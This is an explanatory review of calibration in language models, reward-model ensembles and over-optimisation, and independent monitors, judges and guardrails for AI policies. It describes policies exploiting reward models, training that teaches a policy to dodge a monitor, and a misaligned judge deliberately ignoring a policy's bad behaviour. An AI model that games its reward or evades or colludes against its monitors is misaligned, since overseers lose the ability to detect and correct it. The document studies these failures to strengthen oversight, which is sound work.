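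In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found the same incentive in the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and guessing with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.4 on average.

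### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each option was right, and that post-training made the match significantly worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had found a similar distortion, but dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 largely corrected it. With two options, this changes a probability of 90% to 71%. The same correction worked on several tests, so reinforcement learning had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. More intensive training might do damage that rescaling can't undo.

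Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version with further imitation training were better calibrated than a third version also trained on comparisons between answers. *DiCal* (2026) found the same contrast between the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

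Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because pretraining minimises the loss. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this adjustment if it can predict which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning prevents this, because the answer depends on work the model has yet to do. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were badly calibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when a fairly small share of the samples reached it. Some of the miscalibration in reasoning models therefore comes from step-by-step reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning.

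In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers. Its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.31 to 0.36.

The training algorithm can add to the problem even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to forecast random events and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Two algorithms produced well-calibrated forecasts, but group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, produced very overconfident ones because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

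Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and a model produces two forecasts, 79% and 81%. The higher forecast scores better by 0.025 when the event happens, and the lower one scores better by 0.100 when it doesn't. Since the event happens four times as often as not, these differences cancel out and the forecasts stay near 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the higher forecast gains four times as much as it loses overall, and training pushes the forecasts towards 100%.

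### How well calibrated are recent commercial models?

Tests of commercial models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because companies rarely release the matching base models. The tests do show that overconfidence is common but not inevitable.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score (lower is better), for which random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), while five models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, but that doesn't fully explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, and a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so its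 stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. The average confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of these answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

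The gap was much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model then worked on the other 87.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
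|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The estimates were still useful for choosing problems, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The selection rule may explain part of the overconfidence. Selecting problems with estimates above 50% will favour those whose estimates are too high, just as choosing the highest-valued action favours actions that the critic overvalues.

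### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train for calibration directly by making the reward depend on stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

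p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q equals p, as with forecasts of a robot's success. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For the question it has a 30% chance of answering correctly, the average reward is 0.09 at a confidence of 0.3 and −0.27 at a confidence of 0.9.

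The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model would earn −0.21 for an honest attempt at the 30% question and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty has this flaw even with the correctness reward, since the honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They trained separate copies of the model on maths.

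| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Six unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Six unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

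The results for unfamiliar tasks come from the models trained on HotpotQA. The correctness reward reduced calibration error on the training tasks, probably because the models already stated high confidence and their accuracy rose towards it. It made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy barely changed. Adding the Brier penalty greatly reduced the error on both kinds of task and lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than a percentage point. The error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

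The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, although base models' answer probabilities are usually well calibrated. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of text, which doesn't require the model to state accurately how likely it is to be right. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

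Ma and colleagues found that the Brier reward did reduce accuracy on competition maths. The proof still holds, because it describes the best possible policy and not the path that training takes to reach it. If an overconfident model's more confident responses are also more often right, training can lower its average confidence by making those responses less likely. Their method avoids this by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so the penalty on confidence applies only to the tokens that express it. Part of the confidence target is the group's success rate, so if two of eight attempts are right, that part is 25% for all eight. Across five maths benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone and cut calibration error from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128.

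*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the confidence number a model writes in its text with a separate output that gradient descent can train directly. It reports the best accuracy and calibration in its comparisons on maths and code.

### Can an ensemble of reward models prevent over-optimisation?

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no automatic check, so the reward comes from a reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers, as people would judge it, begins to fall. The policy has found answers that the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members make different mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates would get lower scores from the others.

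*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose an evasive answer scores 5 from one model and 1 from the other four, while a good answer scores 1.5 from all five. The evasive answer wins on the mean, 1.8 to 1.5. It loses on the lowest score, 1 to 1.5, and with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, it loses 0.52 to 1.5.

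Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" quality of every answer. They generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and picked the one the ensemble scored highest. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on drift from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

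Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using data labelled by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on familiar data, but they disagreed more about answers from a policy trained with one of them, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

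Ensembles whose reward models differed in pretraining therefore worked better than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, the program generated 64 summaries and chose the one with the highest score. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy in 90% of cases with varied pretraining, 87.3% with varied fine-tuning only and 85.3% with a single reward model. But pretraining five models takes far more computation than fine-tuning one model five times.

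Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained differently, they all shared some errors. After training with such an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became short and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but err in the same direction far from their training data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model may have learned to favour length well beyond the range people had judged.

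*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training with an ensemble of reward models converges, as the ensemble grows, to the policy that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Suppose every reward model overrates long summaries by 1 point and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared error stays at 1 point. Disagreement between the models can't reveal the shared error, because it affects all of them equally.

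Disagreement between ensemble members is also a weak guide to which answers people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selecting answers this way and cites a similar one from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that it did no better than random selection. They attributed this partly to the ensemble members having started from the same pretrained model.

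*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a single reward model to predict a range of rewards for each answer. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range, and the method uses this width to stabilise training. However, the coverage guarantee depends on new answers resembling the held-out examples, and reinforcement learning steadily moves the policy away from those examples.

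### Stated confidence, agreement and probes

Bayesian adapters can approximate a posterior for part of a language model, but three simpler signals of uncertainty don't require one. These are the confidence expressed in words in the model's answer, how often repeated answers agree, and the output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the network's internal activations.

Damani and colleagues compared several confidence signals for the model they trained only for correctness on HotpotQA. The last row shows the separate model they trained with the confidence reward. The ranking score is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

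| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ranking | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: ranking | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe of the final layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
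| Stated confidence after training with the confidence reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right. The token probabilities still ranked answers well on HotpotQA, although they were far too high. The probe was much better calibrated there, but its weak ranking suggests this was mostly because it had learned the average success rate on that task. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.38. The second language model did better but required training and running another large network. Stated confidence after training with the confidence reward was the best signal on unfamiliar tasks and needed no additional network.

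Agreement among repeated answers can be used to estimate uncertainty without extra training, and it works well for base models that answer directly. But Nakkiran and colleagues ran each model 50 times per question, and their results show that post-training often makes agreement misleading. For example, if a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, a policy that always gives that answer has 100% agreement but is wrong 70% of the time.

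Stated confidence can also depend on factors unrelated to correctness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. Even when stated confidence is calibrated, it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it gives little guidance on which data to collect.

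### Exploration in language-model training

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in the common training algorithms comes mainly from choosing tokens at random. Developers control this randomness with the sampling temperature and sometimes add a reward for policy entropy. The randomness varies individual words but rarely leads a model to pursue an unusual strategy through a long solution. Switching ensemble members at every step would similarly interrupt a game-playing agent's plan.

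*Count Counts* (2025) proposes a bonus for unfamiliar lines of reasoning. It describes existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty as too hard to scale to modern language models, and instead simplifies the uncertainty Bellman equation. When a model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so only the reward is uncertain. The method estimates this uncertainty from how often the model has visited similar states during training. The bonus can be added to group relative policy optimisation.

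Leading recipes have not adopted such bonuses, judging by their published methods. The survey presents structured exploration as an addition to the common algorithms.

Explicit uncertainty estimates may still be useful after training. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose batches of experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they stated an intention to explore was uncorrelated with two of three measures of how much they actually explored, and only weakly correlated with the third. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that supplied an uncertainty estimate.

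## Why might an independent monitor succeed where uncertainty inside the policy has not?

The uncertainty estimate that helped language models choose experiments came from a separate tool. Developers could divide the work the same way for other policies. For example, they could train the robot arm's policy by whatever method works best and add an independent monitor that watches the policy and can stop it, replace its action or call for help.

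### A narrower question

An independent monitor does not change the policy's training. Most leading developers have avoided priors and penalties, which change how a policy learns, and ensembles, which multiply the computation. With a monitor, the arm still racks ordinary mugs as well as before, except when false alarms interrupt it.

The monitor's task is also easier. The policy has to find a sequence of movements that ends with a mug on the rack, while the monitor only has to estimate whether those movements will fail or cause harm. Its estimate doesn't depend on whether the arm grasps the handle or the rim, as long as the grasp works. Engineers can also compare the monitor's forecasts with what happens, but they can't measure the error in an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

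A monitor can use training data and sensor inputs that the policy doesn't. Recordings of a robot dropping mugs are of little use for behaviour cloning, but a monitor needs them to learn to detect failures. It might also read a force sensor in the gripper while the policy relies on cameras.

Finally, engineers can test and replace the monitor separately from the policy. They can run it on recordings of past failures without moving a robot. If it flags all of 300 randomly chosen failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such failures, since a monitor with a 1% miss rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Collecting the recordings may be harder, because a policy that fails in 1% of attempts needs about 30,000 attempts to produce 300 failures, and a new policy may fail in new ways.

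The narrower question can still be hard. To predict that a grip will break a wine glass, a monitor has to distinguish glass from china, and, like the policy, it may never have seen a glass. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* makes the general objection that AI supervisors, like the systems they supervise, can fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers have used separate monitors since the 1990s, an approach called runtime assurance. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing control software while a system is running. In this architecture, a safety check switches between a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable and a simple, highly reliable one (*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a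 lecture based on slides by Lui Sha). According to Crenshaw (2008), the whole system keeps the safety of the simple part and gains the features of the complex one.

Suppose, as a simple example, that nobody has verified a fast new sorting program. A short checker can test whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however bad the new program is.

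A monitor on a moving machine has to act before damage occurs. Suppose a robot arm's wrist approaches a wall at no more than 1 m/s, its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and switching to them takes 0.05 seconds. The wrist travels up to 0.05 metres before the brakes act and up to another v²/2a = 0.1 metres while they stop it. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 0.15 metres from the wall, regardless of how the policy works or how uncertain it is.

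An independent monitor can guarantee that a machine avoids a harm only if a program can detect that harm, the model of the machine is accurate, and the fallback works whenever the monitor switches to it. Preventing a collision with a wall can meet all three conditions. Preventing a wine glass from breaking is harder, because no known formula calculates the glass's breaking force from a camera image. A learned monitor can estimate the risk, but it can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar objects, so it can't provide the same guarantee.

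A monitor also needs a safe fallback, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that doing nothing is not always safe. If a monitor stops a driving policy from steering into a wall, something else still has to steer the car. A highly capable policy may also create a situation that a simpler fallback can't handle. Robotics researchers have methods for calculating which states are recoverable, but it is unclear how to apply them to language models' open-ended tasks.

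A weak fallback limits what even a perfect monitor can achieve. Suppose the policy would fail in 1% of attempts and the fallback fails in 30% of the situations it takes over. A monitor that detects every failure in time still leaves a failure rate of 0.3%.

### The monitor needs calibrated uncertainty too

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes overseeing language models with a cheaper model, called a judge, that checks a more capable policy. The judge gives feedback during training or monitors the policy in use. Because the judge is usually weaker than the policy, it has to escalate cases it can't decide. The paper therefore calls for judges with well-calibrated uncertainty, measured against the most reliable judgement available. Training already makes the policy behave well in common situations, so a monitor matters most in rare or unfamiliar ones,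 where calibration is hardest.

The usual tools for estimating uncertainty have the same drawback in a monitor as in a policy. Bayesian neural networks, dropout and ensembles are often difficult to scale to language models, so developers often use stated confidence, agreement among answers or probes instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already proposed that an agent defer to a person when its reward model is uncertain, but warned that deep learning's uncertainty estimates were not yet good enough for unfamiliar states.

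Estimating uncertainty in a separate monitor takes much less memory than doing so in the policy, if the monitor can be small. Five copies of a failure detector with 100 million parameters take up 1 GB, compared with 70 GB for five copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy. A detector of that size might be enough to recognise a slipping mug, but a monitor that has to evaluate a long computer program probably needs to be a large model itself.

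*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe on a large judge's internal activations, using the Brier score, to estimate the judge's uncertainty. This saves computation because it requires neither repeated answers nor further training of the judge. A company could then send easy cases to a cheap judge and uncertain ones to an expensive judge or a person. But this depends on the probe staying calibrated, and a similar probe in Damani and colleagues' experiments became much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

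Calibration also matters because harmful actions are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a detector that uses little compute catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It raises about 509 alarms, and fewer than 2% are real. DeepMind's document suggests passing such alarms to progressively more precise judges. If a second judge confirms 8 of the 9 harmful actions and clears 98% of the false alarms, a person has about 18 cases to review, but the two stages together miss two harmful actions.

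### How much independence is worth

The share of failures that go undetected is

P(policy fails) × P(monitor misses it | policy fails)

Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time and its monitor misses 10% of failures in a general test. If the two make errors independently, 0.1% of attempts end in an undetected failure. But if the monitor misses 60% of this policy's failures, 0.6% of attempts do. A monitor that misses 20% of failures, but whose errors are independent of the policy's, would be better, leaving only 0.2%.

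Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap as a correlation. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the policy and the monitor have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when their errors overlap as much as possible.

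To apply the formula to a policy, suppose every situation offers one harmful action, which the policy would choose in 1% of situations and the monitor would approve in 10%.

| Share of the policy's failures that the monitor misses | Undetected failures | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.30 |

Even a correlation of 0.17 multiplies undetected failures by six. At these error rates the correlation can't exceed 0.30, which it reaches when the monitor misses every failure.

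### Separately written programs that fail together

Forty years ago, software engineers tested whether developing programs separately makes their errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

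Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. People at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each version went through a million tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this program. Some supporters of multiversion programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately.

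Programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while each program has a 50% chance of failing on the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If we multiplied the two rates, we would expect a pair to fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. A transparent wine glass may be a hard input for any network that relies on a camera.

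Testing can't easily show that failures are independent when they are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If joint failures occurred at a rate of one per billion hours, seeing one would take about 114,000 years of operation on average. Simplex depends less on independence than N-version programming does, because its safety check and fallback are simple enough for engineers to verify directly.

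### Language models that share mistakes

Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making code cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Using one language model to check another relies on a similar assumption, that different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. When one model judged another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared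 mistakes as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

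Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

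People also share errors, but perhaps fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters.

Choosing a monitor from a different company may give little protection. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes that read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

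The formula helps explain why the accuracy of each model mattered so much in these tests. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces joint errors to 6.8%. Correlation matters more when failures are rare. In the example with a 1% failure rate, chance overlap produces undetected failures in only 0.1% of cases, and correlation adds another 0.5%.

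Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the check finds the error. In the other 4 they both accept only the false claim, so their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

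### Making a monitor more independent

Engineers can vary more than the model family.

| What differs | Example for the robot arm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recordings of drops and breakages | Neither dataset includes wine glasses |
| Architecture | A small detector or a physical formula | Different networks learn the same misleading pattern |
| Inputs | A force sensor in the gripper | The sensor responds only once the glass is under pressure |
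| Objective | Predicting failure instead of the next command | Training the policy to avoid alarms makes the monitor less useful |
| Authority | A separate switch that can stop the motors | Stopping may itself cause damage |

New inputs seem especially valuable to a monitor because they can reveal information that the policy's camera image doesn't contain. Separate authority prevents a fault in the policy from disabling the monitor, though it doesn't make the two systems' errors less correlated.

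A separate objective helps only as long as nobody trains the policy against the monitor. Suppose a policy could develop 1,000 harmful behaviours and the monitor detects 900 of them. If training penalises every alarm, it may remove those 900 and leave the other 100. The monitor's miss rate would then rise from 10% to 100%, although the monitor hasn't changed. DeepMind's document therefore recommends checking a policy with different techniques from those used to train it. It also warns that a misaligned judge could deliberately ignore a policy's bad behaviour, and suggests testing judges on realistic synthetic failures.

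### Making the monitor Bayesian

A monitor could also keep a posterior over theories of how the world works and block any action that would be too dangerous under a plausible theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The majority may be wrong about an action, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's.

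A real committee would include absurd theories, so the method keeps only the plausible ones. It uses the same test as Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator, in which a lower threshold α keeps more theories. The monitor then rejects an action a if

highest P(harm | a, theory) among the retained theories > C

where C is the largest acceptable risk. Suppose the arm is about to grip an unfamiliar object and three theories remain.

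| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | 90% | 1% |
| Slippery object | 9% | 5% |
| Fragile object | 1% | 80% |

If C were 10%, a monitor that used the average prediction, about 2%, would allow the grip. A monitor that uses the highest estimate in the set rejects the grip when α = 0.005, because the set still includes the fragile-object theory. When α = 0.05, the set no longer includes that theory, the highest remaining estimate is 5%, and the monitor allows the grip.

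Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. Like the imitator's guarantee, this requires the true theory to be among the candidates and α to be less than δ times that theory's prior probability. If the prior is 0.1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.005%. Any theory with more than about that share of the posterior could then block an action, so the monitor might allow very little.

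The rule was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The average reward from each lever depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were only 1,024 possible theories and exact Bayesian updating was easy. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a set limit. With α close to zero, the monitor prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the monitor performed much like one that used the average prediction.

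The risk accepted on each action also adds up. At C = 0.1, explosions were common even with a monitor that knew the true theory, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each leave only about a 7% chance of avoiding an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list open problems to solve before the approach is practical, including how to limit excessive caution, estimate the posterior efficiently and find the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough. Errors in a neural network's approximation could also give the policy loopholes to exploit. The approach must therefore solve the scaling problem that has kept Bayesian methods out of large policies.

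### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, built around a posterior that favours simple theories consistent with the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops its central component, a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor's training data separate established facts from records of what people have claimed. To avoid giving the Predictor an incentive to influence the world, training rewards it for matching the posterior given a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after someone uses its answers.

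The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm H with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is now the limit on added risk. If releasing an answer raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is 0.70, and if it raises the risk from 50% to 51%, the difference is 0.04. With α = 0.5, the system would withhold only the first answer, although both add one percentage point of risk.

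LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. The same rule could block a robot's proposed action, as long as a safe alternative is available.

The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and training can increase that share by a factor of at most K, then

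P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ K × R

If R were one in a million and K were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can calculate R or K directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors wrongly approved any given message and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would approve all 10,000. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to distrust such a small figure, because one missing fact about the chatbot's effects could make the Predictor misjudge all 10,000.

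The 2026 argument addresses the danger that a Predictor develops hidden goals. It explicitly excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute, and it doesn't establish that the dataset contains enough information to recognise every hazard. If the data contain almost nothing about how wine glasses break, an honest Predictor could still underestimate the risk that a grip will break one, which is the problem epistemic uncertainty estimates were supposed to solve.

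The argument also excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for a car in motion. It also assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the risk would grow from 0.01% to about 1.5%, although each answer was within a limit of 0.5.

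### Uncertainty for exploring and collecting data

Plaut argues that an agent should recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help, partly because constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If agents did this, one person could supervise many of them. Each agent would also need a cautious way to behave until help arrived.

The evidence for existing detectors is mixed. Plaut reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over, and compared ways of deciding when to ask. Using ensembles to decide did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were asking when the policy's highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability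 at every step. The fixed-probability method worked because the agent is often doing badly when a level runs long, and a longer level gives it more chances to ask. Plaut notes that this method would be less useful if pursuing the wrong goal caused immediate harm.

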